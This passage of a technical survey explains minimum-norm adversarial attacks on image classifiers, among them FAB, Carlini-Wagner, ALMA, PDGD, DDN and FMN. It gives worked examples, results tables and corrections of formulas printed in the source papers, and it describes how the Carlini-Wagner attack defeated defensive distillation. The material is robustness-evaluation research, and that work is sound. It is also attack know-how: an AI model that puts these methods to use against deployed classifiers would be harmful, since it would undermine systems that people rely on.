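1. Run DeepFool from the current point until the class changes, ending at x̃.
2. Compute w, the gradient at x̃ of the new class's logit minus the original class's logit.
3. Replace the edit x̃ − x with its projection onto w, where x is the original input:

   d = [(x̃ − x)·w / ‖w‖₂²] w

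4. If x + d still has the original class, return to the first step and continue from there. Otherwise stop.

If x̃ lies on the boundary, the third step gives the shortest edit from x to the flat surface tangent to the boundary at x̃. This step projects the original input, whereas DeepFool projects the current point onto an approximate boundary. The step multiplies the edit's length by the cosine of the angle between the edit and w, so it never lengthens the edit, but it may move the edited input back across the boundary.

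This happens in the second curved example. DeepFool first reaches the boundary with an edit of length 2.32. Realignment shortens the edit to 2.09, which is too short to reach the boundary, so DeepFool runs again and returns to it at 2.29. The next round ends at 2.26, compared with the minimum of 2.21. (These figures leave out the small overshoot.) In the ellipse example, the realigned edit is still past the boundary, so the algorithm stops after one round. Realignment alone shortens the edit only from 0.667 to 0.664, but it also corrects the direction. A line search then gives 0.4638, which equals the true minimum to four decimal places.

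Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of alternating the two operations on a small CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool alone gave a median edit length of 0.15. One DeepFool step followed by one realignment gave 0.13, and one step followed by three realignments gave 0.14. They suggest that repeated realignment may undo DeepFool's progress toward the boundary. Running DeepFool until the class changed before each realignment gave 0.10, so they chose this version.

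Their edits are closer to parallel but still far from exactly parallel. The average cosine rose to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on WRN-28-10, which correspond to angles of about 44 and 37 degrees. They proved convergence for each of the two operations separately but not for the whole algorithm. A targeted version reached the required class for 98.2% of images, and they did not know why it failed on the rest.

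### FAB: staying in range and close to the start

Croce and Hein (2019) had already proposed a different fix in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Their attack, FAB, also finds the nearest approximate boundary at each step, but handles the rest of the step differently.

FAB takes the allowed range into account when it projects, whereas DeepFool projects as though there were no limits and then clips any value outside the range. In the earlier example with the boundary 10 − 3d₁ − 4d₂ = 0 and d₂ limited to 1, clipping turns DeepFool's first step into (1.2, 1), leaving a margin of 2.4. Each later step removes only 36% of the remaining margin. FAB finds the exact answer, (2, 1), in a single projection, which takes about as long to calculate as sorting the input's coordinates. If no point on the approximate boundary lies within the range, FAB moves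 to the corner of the range closest to that boundary.

Range limits also alter the parallel-gradient condition. In this example, the shortest allowed edit, (2, 1), isn't parallel to the gradient, (3, 4). The edit has to be parallel to the gradient only in the coordinates that are free to move in both directions. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues clip SuperDeepFool's images to the allowed range, so their realignment step does not account for the altered condition.

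The second change draws the search back toward the original input. FAB projects both the current point x_i and the original input x onto the same approximate boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two results:

x_{i+1} = (1 − α)(x_i + ηδ_i) + αx + αηδ_x

Here δ_i and δ_x are the steps from x_i and x to the approximate boundary, and η is an overshoot factor. FAB clips the result to the range if the overshoot takes it outside. With α = 0 this would be close to DeepFool. When x_i is on the boundary and no range limit applies, x + δ_x is exactly SuperDeepFool's realigned point. FAB is therefore a mixture of the two projections, with the weight on the second set by

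α = min(‖δ_i‖ / (‖δ_i‖ + ‖δ_x‖), α_max)

Croce and Hein limited α to 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the approximation is reliable only near x_i, and the original input may be far from it.

Third, FAB continues after the class has changed. Whenever it finds a misclassified point, it records the point if it is the closest to x so far, then shortens the edit by 10% and continues from there. Shortening the edit also improves its direction, because the next step toward the boundary restores the part of the edit perpendicular to the boundary but not the part parallel to it. After a fixed number of iterations, FAB moves the best point closer to the boundary by estimating where the margin is zero on the line back to x. If the margin is g(x) at x and −m at the misclassified point, the fraction of the edit to remove is m/(g(x) + m). The formula in the paper mistakenly adds the two signed logit differences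 in the denominator instead of subtracting them.

With a 5% overshoot, FAB's first edit in the ellipse example has a length of 0.700, which is longer than DeepFool's. The second has a length of 0.474 and the third 0.471. The direction improves more slowly than the length, so FAB needs many more iterations than DeepFool. Croce and Hein used 100 iterations and up to 100 restarts from random points near the original input.

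The boundary projection attack from *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar idea. It quickly reaches the boundary, then moves along it while reducing the size of the edit.

### Reported lengths and costs

Croce and Hein compared the average L2 norms of DeepFool's and FAB's edits. On an ordinary MNIST network, DeepFool's averaged 1.13 and FAB's 1.00. On three CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's edits were 30 to 33% longer than FAB's. The averages were 0.28 against 0.21 on the ordinary network, and 0.96 against 0.73 and 0.91 against 0.70 on the two with adversarial training.

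The largest difference was on an MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks, where DeepFool's changes averaged 4.95 in size and FAB's averaged 1.12. With changes of up to 2 allowed, the network still classified 91.6% of images correctly against DeepFool, but only 15.6% against a single run of FAB and 0.2% against FAB with 100 restarts. Most of the network's apparent robustness therefore came from DeepFool's failure to find smaller changes that existed.

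Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later compared all three methods. The table gives the median L2 norm of the edits, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, robust | 5.31 (43) | 1.37 (52) | 3.34 (10,000) |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 0.26 (14) | 0.09 (25) | 0.11 (100) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.31 (23) | 0.09 (37) | 0.10 (900) |
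| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 1.36 (34) | 0.80 (49) | 0.81 (900) |

SuperDeepFool found much shorter edits than DeepFool with modestly more computation. Compared with FAB, it mainly needed fewer gradients, except on the robust MNIST network, where FAB's edits were more than twice as long. A line search explains only part of the improvement over DeepFool. In a separate comparison on WRN-28-10, adding the line search shortened DeepFool's edits from 0.19 to 0.16 and SuperDeepFool's from 0.10 to 0.09. The paper does not explain why DeepFool's figure without the line search is 0.19 in this comparison but 0.26 in the main one.

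The gradient counts are harder to compare than the lengths. FAB ran for at least 100 iterations in these tests, so its 100 gradients on CIFAR-10 amount to one per iteration and its 10,000 on MNIST to at least ten. Both datasets have ten classes, so the two counts do not seem to follow the same rule. Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, treating the gradients of all the logits as one backward pass. In an L∞ test on one network, Cinà and colleagues recorded 317 forward and 1,573 backward passes for the original FAB code, compared with 48 and 47 for one implementation of DeepFool.

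For datasets with many classes, Croce and Hein also offer a version of FAB that considers only the boundary between the original class and one other class at a time, starting with the second most likely class. Each iteration needs the gradient of only one logit difference, so the amount of computation no longer grows with the number of classes. Each restart can try another high-scoring class, and any misclassification counts as a success.

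## Putting distance and misclassification into one objective

DeepFool steps toward the decision boundary, and FAB also biases its steps toward the original input. A penalty method combines distance and misclassification in a single function, which a general-purpose optimiser then minimises. Szegedy's L-BFGS search worked this way. Carlini and Wagner refined the idea into an attack that became a standard baseline for later L2 methods.

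### The penalty and its weight

The basic objective is:

minimise ‖d‖₂² + c · max(g(x + d), 0)

The second term is positive while the decision stands and zero once it flips. The weight c sets how much the search will lengthen the edit to bring the margin down. (In Szegedy's version, c multiplied the length instead.)

Take the earlier example, g = 10 − 3d₁ − 4d₂. Before the edit reaches the boundary, the objective is lowest where the gradients of its two terms cancel, at 2d = c(3, 4), which gives an edit of length 2.5c. At c = 0.4 the edit is (0.6, 0.8), with length 1. It minimises the objective but does not change the class, because the margin is still 5. At c = 0.8 the edit is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2 and lies exactly on the boundary.

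Raising c further leaves the lowest point on the boundary. Just short of the boundary, the penalty pushes the edit outward with strength 5c and the distance term pulls it back with strength 4, so the push at least matches the pull for every c from 0.8 upward. Just past the boundary, only the pull remains.

The method also works on the curved example, g = 10 − 3d₁ − 4d₂ + d₁². When c is about 1.04 or more, the objective is lowest at the minimum-norm edit, (0.76, 2.07), which has length 2.21. The penalty search finds a shorter edit than DeepFool's, which had length 2.32, because its objective always measures length from the original input. In these examples the objective has only one minimum, but for a neural network it can have many.

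For a straight boundary, the smallest sufficient c is twice the boundary distance divided by the length of the gradient. We don't know the distance in advance, and the gradient depends on the scale of the logits. If we multiply every logit by 100, the smallest sufficient c in the first example falls from 0.8 to 0.008. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Rony, Granger and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the best c varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models.

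Setting c very high for every image tends to produce longer edits than necessary, because an optimiser takes steps of finite size. With a large c, the first steps go in the direction that reduces the penalty fastest, and distance has almost no influence on them. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but found longer edits. The smallest c that worked gave an edit within 5% of the shortest found with any c for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

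### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The L2 attack looks for the closest image that the network assigns to a chosen class t:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)
where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)
and f(x′) = max((the largest z_j(x′) among all j other than t) − z_t(x′), −κ)

The optimiser adjusts w, and the formula in the second line converts w into an image. For an untargeted search, we can replace the difference of logits with the margin g.

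The full procedure is:

1. Pick a value of c.
2. Run the optimiser for a fixed number of iterations, starting from the original image or close to it.
3. If the result belongs to class t, lower c. Otherwise raise it.
4. Repeat from step 2, and return the closest image that reached class t.

The tanh function takes values between −1 and 1, so any w gives pixels between 0 and 1. (A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so the implementation adjusts the scaling slightly.) Carlini and Wagner compared this with two kinds of clipping. Clipping the image after each step can disrupt an optimiser with momentum, because its stored state doesn't account for the clipping. Clipping inside the objective gives any out-of-range pixel a zero derivative, so the pixel gets stuck. In their tests, clipping inside the objective made the edits 12 to 24% longer than tanh did. Clipping after each step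 did about as well as tanh, so the change of variable is convenient but not essential.

The confidence parameter κ sets how far past the boundary the penalty keeps pushing. At κ = 0 it stops at a tie, as a minimum-norm search requires. At κ = 5, the edit in the straight-line example would have to lower the margin to −5, increasing its length from 2 to 3. The longer edits produced by a higher κ are more likely to make a second model misclassify too. Between two MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data, the transfer rate rose with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20.

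Carlini and Wagner use the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each coordinate using running averages of recent gradients. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, found equally good edits but took longer. To avoid poor local minima, they also start the search from several random points around the original image, no farther away than the closest adversarial example found so far. Finally, they round each pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. Rounding can undo a very small edit, in which case they restore the misclassification by changing one pixel at a time.

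### Seven candidate losses

Carlini and Wagner chose f by testing seven losses on 1,000 images, with 20 values of c for each image and 10,000 iterations for each value. The table gives their MNIST results for a randomly chosen target class, with the tanh change of variables.

| What the loss measures | Average L2 length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of logits, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
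| Difference of logits, smoothed | 3.53 | 100% |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| Cross-entropy, the usual training loss | 4.35 | 100% |
| Difference of probabilities, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% |
| Difference of probabilities, smoothed | 3.47 | 44% |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |

The lengths are averaged over successful edits only, so the 3.22 in the fifth row covers less than half of the images, probably the easier ones. The difference of logits gave the shortest edits among the losses that always succeeded.

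Two of the printed formulas contain errors. The cross-entropy formula would push the image away from the target class, and the logarithmic formula takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so the difference between these two rows is hard to interpret. The average of 3.47 for the best-performing loss is also about twice the figure in the attack's main MNIST results, which the paper does not explain.

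To explain the failures, Carlini and Wagner followed the target's logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The logit changes almost linearly (correlation above 0.9), so the probability stays close to zero at first and then climbs steeply. A loss built on the probability therefore needs a very large c to start the search, but that c is far too large near the boundary. For the loss in the last row, the average c was a million. The slope of a logit loss stays roughly constant, so one value of c can suit the whole search.

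They apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, which they call the worst performer, but the explanation does not fit as well there. With two classes, the cross-entropy of the target is log(1 + e^g), and its gradient is close to ∇g when g is large. In the table, cross-entropy gives longer edits but never fails.

### Results and cost

Carlini and Wagner compared the attack with their own implementation of DeepFool. DeepFool is untargeted, so the fair comparison is with the attack's results for the nearest class. The attack succeeded for every target class tested. The table gives the average L2 norms.

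| Dataset | DeepFool | Nearest class | Random class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

DeepFool's changes were about 1.6 times as long as those from Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST, 5 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times as long on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network already misclassified 20% of the unmodified test images, and Carlini and Wagner count these as distance zero in their nearest-class average. This lowers the average but cannot account for a fivefold difference.

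Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, found a much smaller gap. They excluded images the model already misclassified. On ordinary networks, DeepFool's edits were 12% longer than the Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST and 28% longer on CIFAR-10. On a reduced version of ImageNet, where they limited the Carlini-Wagner attack to 1,000 iterations for each c, DeepFool's edits were shorter, averaging 0.54 against 0.75. The Carlini-Wagner attack had its largest advantage on an MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks, where its edits averaged 2.08 and DeepFool's averaged 5.03.

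The search is slow because it runs a whole optimisation for every value of c. With 20 values and 10,000 iterations each, it takes 200,000 iterations, or 400,000 queries, for one image and one target class. Some of these iterations are a precaution, since Adam came within 95% of its final result in the first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. Carlini and Wagner estimated that their attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 methods, though it never took more than a few minutes for one input.

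### Defensive distillation

The choice of logits had its clearest effect on a defence called defensive distillation, which had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender follows four steps:

1. Train a network whose softmax divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again at temperature T.
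4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

The second network learns logits about T times larger than usual to make up for the division by T during training. The logits stay large when the defender removes the division. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average at T = 100, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

Logits of this size break any search that depends on the softmax output. If one class leads another by 110, the second class's probability relative to the first is e^(−110), which is too small for the usual 32-bit format. The computer rounds it to zero, and the gradient also becomes zero. This stopped the L-BFGS search, and it also stopped DeepFool as Carlini and Wagner applied it. L-BFGS no longer failed when they replaced cross-entropy with their logit loss, which showed that the optimiser had not caused the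 failure.

Carlini and Wagner's own attack succeeded on every image. For the nearest class, the average distance was 1.7 on the distilled MNIST network and 1.36 on the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the distances were 0.36 and 0.17. Carlini and Wagner describe their attack as only slightly less effective on distilled networks, but the CIFAR-10 distance more than doubled. It was still less than half the distance DeepFool had needed on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

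They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The defence's inventors had reported that attack success fell from 91% to 0.5% over this range. With the logit-based attack, the average distance had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05), so raising the temperature had disabled the older attacks without moving the boundary. As a second test, they made high-confidence edits on an ordinary network and applied them to a distilled one, without using the distilled network's gradients. At κ = 40, these edits transferred almost every time.

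### ALMA: estimating the weight during the search

In the straight-line example, the threshold of 0.8 is the Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which the gradients of the distance and the weighted margin cancel at the solution. A binary search finds this weight by trial and error. The augmented Lagrangian method estimates it from the current margin, raising the weight while the class is unchanged and lowering it after the class flips.

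The textbook version minimises the objective almost completely before each change of weight. Rony and colleagues found this too slow for attacks. Their method, ALMA, updates the weight μ and the image together at every iteration:

1. Compute y, the margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits.
2. Compute the slope of the penalty at y, which gives a new estimate μ̂ of the weight.
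3. Set μ to αμ + (1 − α)μ̂.
4. Take a gradient step on the distance plus the penalty, and clip the image to the allowed range.

The division in the first step makes y independent of the scale of the logits, so inflating them as defensive distillation does would leave it unchanged. The slope in the second step is

μ̂ = μ + 2μρy + ½ρ²y² if y ≥ 0
μ̂ = μ / (1 − ρy)² if y < 0

where ρ sets how strongly the weight reacts. Suppose μ and ρ are both 1 and α is 0.9. If y = 0.5, the class still stands, μ̂ is 2.125 and μ rises to about 1.11. If y = −0.5, the class has flipped, μ̂ is 0.44 and μ falls to about 0.94. On the boundary y is zero and μ does not change. If ALMA has found no adversarial example and y has not fallen by at least 5% over ten iterations, it raises ρ by 20%.

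Without the averaging in the third step, μ kept spiking, and each spike pushed the image far past the boundary. For one MNIST image, averaging shortened the final edit from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also keeps the step size constant until it finds a misclassified image, then gradually reduces it to a hundredth of its starting value.

The table shows the median L2 norms that Rony and colleagues report, with the number of queries per image in brackets. Each figure is a geometric mean over three or four networks, most of them trained to resist attacks.

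| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 values of c, up to 1,000 iterations each | undefined (17,286) | 0.40 (15,950) | 0.57 (14,494) |
| FAB, 1,000 iterations | 1.77 (12,001) | 0.41 (12,001) | 0.35 (27,010) |
| ALMA, 100 iterations | 2.38 (200) | 0.40 (200) | 0.38 (200) |
| ALMA, 1,000 iterations | 1.61 (2,000) | 0.38 (2,000) | 0.35 (2,000) |

On CIFAR-10, ALMA with 100 iterations matched the Carlini-Wagner attack using about one eightieth of the queries. On ImageNet, it found edits a third shorter. Giving Carlini-Wagner ten times as many iterations per value of c did not improve its median on either dataset. On MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner median is undefined because the attack succeeded on only 3% of images for one of the four networks. ALMA needed 1,000 iterations on MNIST, where 100 gave edits almost 50% longer. With 1,000 iterations, ALMA was the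 only attack in the L2 comparison to succeed on every image in all three datasets. Its main advantages over FAB were fewer queries and more reliable success, since its edits were only slightly shorter on CIFAR-10 and no shorter on ImageNet.

### PDGD: a game between the edit and the weight

Matyasko and Chau describe the search as a game between two players. One changes the edit d to lower

λ₁‖d‖₂ + λ₂ log(1 + e^(g(x + d)))

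and the other changes the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which always add up to 1. This is primal-dual gradient descent, or PDGD, where "primal" refers to the edit and "dual" to the weights. The logarithm is a smooth stand-in for the condition that the class must change, because the optimiser needs a gradient. The second player ignores this stand-in and checks the predicted class itself. While the class stands, λ₂ should rise, and after it flips, λ₂ should fall. The simplest rule that does this is

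λ₂ ← λ₂e^θ while the class stands
λ₂ ← λ₂e^(−θ) once it has flipped

followed by dividing both weights by their sum. Multiplying keeps the weights positive. With θ = 0.1, the learning rate that Matyasko and Chau start from, each update changes λ₂ by about 10% before the division. They also smooth the weight with a running average, as ALMA does. The printed formula for the second player has the condition the wrong way round and would raise λ₂ after a success, so an implementer should follow their explanation in words.

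The proximal form, PDPGD, treats the norm separately. It first takes a gradient step of size t on the logarithmic term alone, which gives a provisional edit v. It then shortens v:

d = max(0, 1 − tλ₁/(λ₂‖v‖₂)) · v

This shortens the edit by a fixed length tλ₁/λ₂ without changing its direction. If v has length 2 and tλ₁/λ₂ is 0.1, the new edit is 0.95v. The proximal form matters most for the L0, L1 and L∞ norms, which do not have a usable gradient everywhere. The L2 norm lacks one only at zero, so ordinary PDGD can also minimise it.

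Each run of PDGD takes 500 iterations. Matyasko and Chau used 100 random restarts on the first two datasets and 10 on the third. The table gives the average L2 norms on ordinary networks and on networks trained against L∞ attacks.

| Network | Carlini-Wagner | FAB | PDGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 2.08 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.202 |
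| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 0.728 | 0.715 | 0.695 |
| Reduced ImageNet, ordinary | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Reduced ImageNet, L∞-trained | 2.34 | 2.35 | 2.10 |

Matyasko and Chau report that their attack improves on the second-best L2 attack by an average of 3.8% on MNIST, 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and 4.2% on the reduced ImageNet. Some of this improvement may come from tuning, since they chose their own attack's learning rate for each model but list a single setting for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

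The gain in speed was larger. With 10 restarts, their L2 attack processed 1,000 MNIST images in 122 seconds, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took 3,758 seconds. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks took 1,157 and 15,230 seconds. Using 100 restarts instead of 10 took about eight or nine times as long and made the edits only slightly shorter.

Both methods remain in use. Scionis and colleagues automatically selected combinations of attacks by how much each run improved the result per query. Their largest L2 combination uses about half of its 12,000 queries on PDGD and a quarter on ALMA. The Carlini-Wagner attack was not among the candidates, so its absence from the combination is not evidence of how well it would have done.

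### The log-barrier attack: starting on the far side

The penalty methods above normally start at or near the original image and push outward. Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman (2019), in *The LogBarrier adversarial attack*, do the opposite. They add more and more noise to the image until the network misclassifies it, then move inward while keeping it misclassified. The objective is

minimise ‖d‖₂² − λ log(−g(x + d))

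On the far side of the boundary, −g is the lead of the new class. As this lead shrinks to zero, the second term grows without limit and keeps the search from crossing back. Lowering λ in stages lets the search get closer to the boundary. In the straight-line example, the solution has length 2.22 at λ = 1 and 2.02 at λ = 0.1, approaching 2 as λ approaches zero. If a step crosses the boundary, the attack moves back toward the previous point until the image is misclassified again.

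On MNIST, the log-barrier attack's perturbations had an average L2 norm of 1.29, compared with 1.27 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. On a deep CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations were smaller, averaging 0.12 against 0.24, and their size varied far less from image to image. Finlay and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with a software library's default settings, so better settings might have narrowed the CIFAR-10 gap.

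## Shrinking and growing the search radius

Penalty methods use much of their computation to find the right weight between distance and misclassification. Another family of attacks needs no such weight. At each step, the search fixes the length of the edit, called the radius, and adjusts the edit's direction to favor misclassification. It then shortens the radius if the edit flips the classifier's decision and lengthens it if not.

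### Rerunning a fixed-budget attack

The turning step comes from projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual fixed-budget attack, which is best known from Aleksander Mądry and colleagues' work on adversarial training. Like the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues, PGD alternates gradient steps with projection. After each step, the L2 version scales any edit longer than the budget ε back to length ε and clips values to the allowed range.

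A PGD run only shows whether the attack succeeded at one radius. To estimate the distance to the boundary, one can bisect, trying a smaller radius after each success and a larger one after each failure. In the straight-line example g = 10 − 3d₁ − 4d₂, where the boundary is 2 away, bisecting the interval from 0 to 5 gives radii of 2.5, 1.25, 1.875, 2.19 and 2.03. Each radius requires a complete run of the attack.

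Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, timed this procedure on 128 CIFAR-10 images under the L∞ norm, using Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Trying five budgets took 18 or 20 seconds, depending on the loss, and gave a median change of 0.054. A single run of an attack that adapts its radius took about 5 seconds and gave a median of 0.053. A fixed-budget attack doesn't favor smaller changes within its budget, so the bisected answers fall close to the budgets tried. The median of 0.054 is about 14/255, the fourth budget for a typical image.

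Bisection also assumes that no edit exists at a given radius whenever a run fails there. If an edit does exist and the run missed it, all the later radii are too large.

### DDN: changing the radius at every step

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, change the radius during a single run. Their attack, DDN, came two years before ALMA, which some of the same researchers developed. It starts with no edit and a radius ε of 1, then repeats:

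1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current point and scale it to length α.
2. Add this step to the current edit.
3. If the current point was already misclassified, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
4. Rescale the edit to length ε, and clip the image to the allowed range.

At the end, DDN returns the shortest edit that changed the class. Rony and colleagues set γ to 0.05, so the radius changes by 5% per step, and gradually reduce α from 1 to 0.01. Scaling the gradient in the first operation matters because the cross-entropy gradient is tiny when the network is confident and grows by orders of magnitude during the search. The printed pseudocode adds each new step to the edit before it was rescaled, but the paper's written explanation adds it to the rescaled edit, which is the version to implement.

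In the straight-line example, the gradient has the same direction everywhere, so the edit always points along (3, 4) and only its length changes. The radius grows from 1 to 1.05, then to 1.10, reaching 1.98 after the fourteenth increase and 2.08 after the fifteenth, which crosses the boundary. It then shrinks to 1.97, which is too short, and grows again to 2.07.

From here the radius oscillates around 2. An increase and a reduction together multiply it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, or 1 − γ², so the successful radii slowly shrink. After 45 steps, the search succeeds at 2.002. Two steps later the radius is 1.997, which is too short, so it rises to 2.10 and the slow decrease starts again. After 100 steps, the shortest successful edit still has length 2.002.

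The turning step matters when the boundary is curved. If g = 10 − 3d₁ − 4d₂ + d₁² and the radius stays at 2.21, just above the true minimum, an edit of that length along the initial gradient is (1.33, 1.77), with a margin of 0.71. Four steps of length 1, each followed by rescaling, turn the edit to (0.78, 2.07) and bring the margin just below zero. DeepFool's edit for the same problem had length 2.32. At a fixed radius, the edit stops turning only when it meets the parallel-gradient condition. Longer edits can also meet that condition, so the search can still settle on the wrong part of the boundary.

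Rony and colleagues chose the 5% rate so that the radius could shrink within 100 steps from 1 to roughly the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. The fixed starting radius slows the search on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where the median edit was 0.13 and the radius needs about 40 reductions to get that small.

### DDN's results

The table gives the average L2 norm of successful untargeted edits on 1,000 images per dataset. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had the same designs as Carlini and Wagner's, and the ImageNet network was Inception v3.

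| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | DeepFool, up to 100 steps | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 | 1.97 | 1.46 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 0.380 | 0.383 | 0.362 |

With 100 steps, DDN found edits whose length was within 5% of the Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST, and it found shorter edits than that attack on the other two datasets. It processed the 1,000 ImageNet images in about 10 minutes, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took more than 35 hours. DDN's only failures were on 0.4% of the ImageNet images at 100 steps. DeepFool failed on a quarter of the MNIST images.

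On ImageNet, DeepFool's median edit was shorter, at 0.27 compared with 0.32 for DDN at 1,000 steps. Rounding may explain the difference, because DDN rounded its images to 256 brightness levels at every step, and Rony and colleagues do not mention doing the same for DeepFool. An edit of length 0.27, spread evenly over Inception's 268,203 input numbers, changes each number by about an eighth of a brightness level, which rounding would erase.

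In targeted tests with 1,000 steps, DDN's edits were about as long as the Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST and 2% longer on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, their average length was 0.84, compared with 0.96 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the 0.96 came from a different experiment in Carlini and Wagner's own paper.

DDN was also fast enough to use in training. At each training step, Rony and colleagues ran it for 100 iterations, capped the length of the edits, and trained the network on the edited images. They then took the shortest edit that Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool or DDN found for each image. The training raised the median length of these edits from 1.39 to 2.55 on MNIST and from 0.12 to 0.82 on CIFAR-10. Networks from Mądry's group had medians of 1.83 and 0.58, but that group had trained them against L∞ attacks, which puts them at a disadvantage in an L2 test.

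The same measurements show that DDN can miss shorter edits. On the MNIST network from Mądry's group, DDN's edits averaged 1.84 after 1,000 steps. Taking the shortest of the three attacks' edits for each image reduced the average to 1.69.

### FMN: estimating the radius from the gradient

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, removed the need to choose a starting radius. Their attack, FMN, uses the formula for a straight boundary to estimate where the boundary is. It sets the radius ε in one of three ways, where d is the current edit:

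- before the first success, ε = ‖d‖₂ + g/‖∇g‖₂
- after a success, if the current edit fails, ε grows by a factor of 1 + γ
- if the current edit succeeds, ε shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ, or to the length of the shortest successful edit so far if that is smaller

In the straight-line example, FMN's first estimate is 10/5 = 2, which is the exact distance. DDN took 15 steps to pass that distance. With a step size of 1, FMN's estimate stays at 2 throughout, and its edit has length 1 after one step and 2 after two, which puts it exactly on the boundary. FMN counts only a negative margin as a success, so in this idealised case it would need a slight overshoot, as DeepFool does.

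The rate γ shrinks as the search goes on. At step k of K, it is

γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ_0 − γ_K)(1 + cos(kπ/K))

With γ_0 = 0.05 and γ_K = 0.0001, FMN's radius changes by 5% per step at the start, 2.5% halfway through and 0.01% at the end. DDN's radius changes by 5% at every step.

FMN also lowers the difference of logits, whereas DDN raises the cross-entropy. Both methods shorten an edit that is longer than ε, but only DDN stretches one that is shorter. Pintor and colleagues argue that this constant stretching hinders the search under other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels.

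FMN can use other norms if the projection and the distance estimate are changed. For L∞, the estimate is the margin divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute components, or 10/7 ≈ 1.43 in the example. For L1, it is the margin divided by the largest absolute component, or 10/4 = 2.5. Both match the exact distances for the straight boundary. For L0, the projection keeps only the largest changes, up to the number that ε allows.

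Pintor and colleagues compared median L2 lengths after 1,000 forward passes, using 1,000 test images per dataset. In the table, the first figure in each cell uses one setting for all images. The figure in brackets uses the best result for each image from 10 or more runs with different settings or starting points. IBP trains a network using guaranteed bounds on its outputs.

| Network | FAB | DDN | FMN |
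|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.54 (1.45) | 1.47 (1.46) | 1.61 (1.41) |
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 1.59 (1.36) | 2.01 (1.71) | 1.42 (1.23) |
| MNIST, L2-trained | 2.81 (2.62) | 2.62 (2.56) | 2.61 (2.50) |
| MNIST, IBP-trained | 16.30 (2.97) | 1.15 (0.79) | 1.56 (0.94) |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 0.77 (0.66) | 0.66 (0.64) | 0.67 (0.61) |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained with extra data | 1.11 (0.72) | 0.77 (0.73) | 0.74 (0.69) |
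| CIFAR-10, L2-trained | 1.06 (0.94) | 0.91 (0.91) | 0.91 (0.91) |

With one setting for all images, DDN found shorter edits than FMN on three networks, FMN found shorter edits on three others, and they tied on the seventh. FMN did better when the best run was chosen separately for each image. Pintor and colleagues conclude that FMN is less sensitive to its settings than other attacks, but the L2 results do not support this in the comparison with DDN, because moving to a single setting lengthened FMN's edits by a larger percentage than DDN's on five of the seven networks.

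FMN did worse than DDN on the IBP-trained network. Pintor and colleagues suggest that robust networks may have noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images, which hinder the first steps. In flat regions, the distance estimate also divides by a gradient close to zero, which gives a huge radius.

On five of the seven networks, FMN needed between 7 and 28 forward passes to come within 10% of its final L2 result. It needed 94 on the L∞-trained MNIST network and 190 on the IBP-trained one. These counts use the best run for each image, so they leave out the forward passes used in the other runs.

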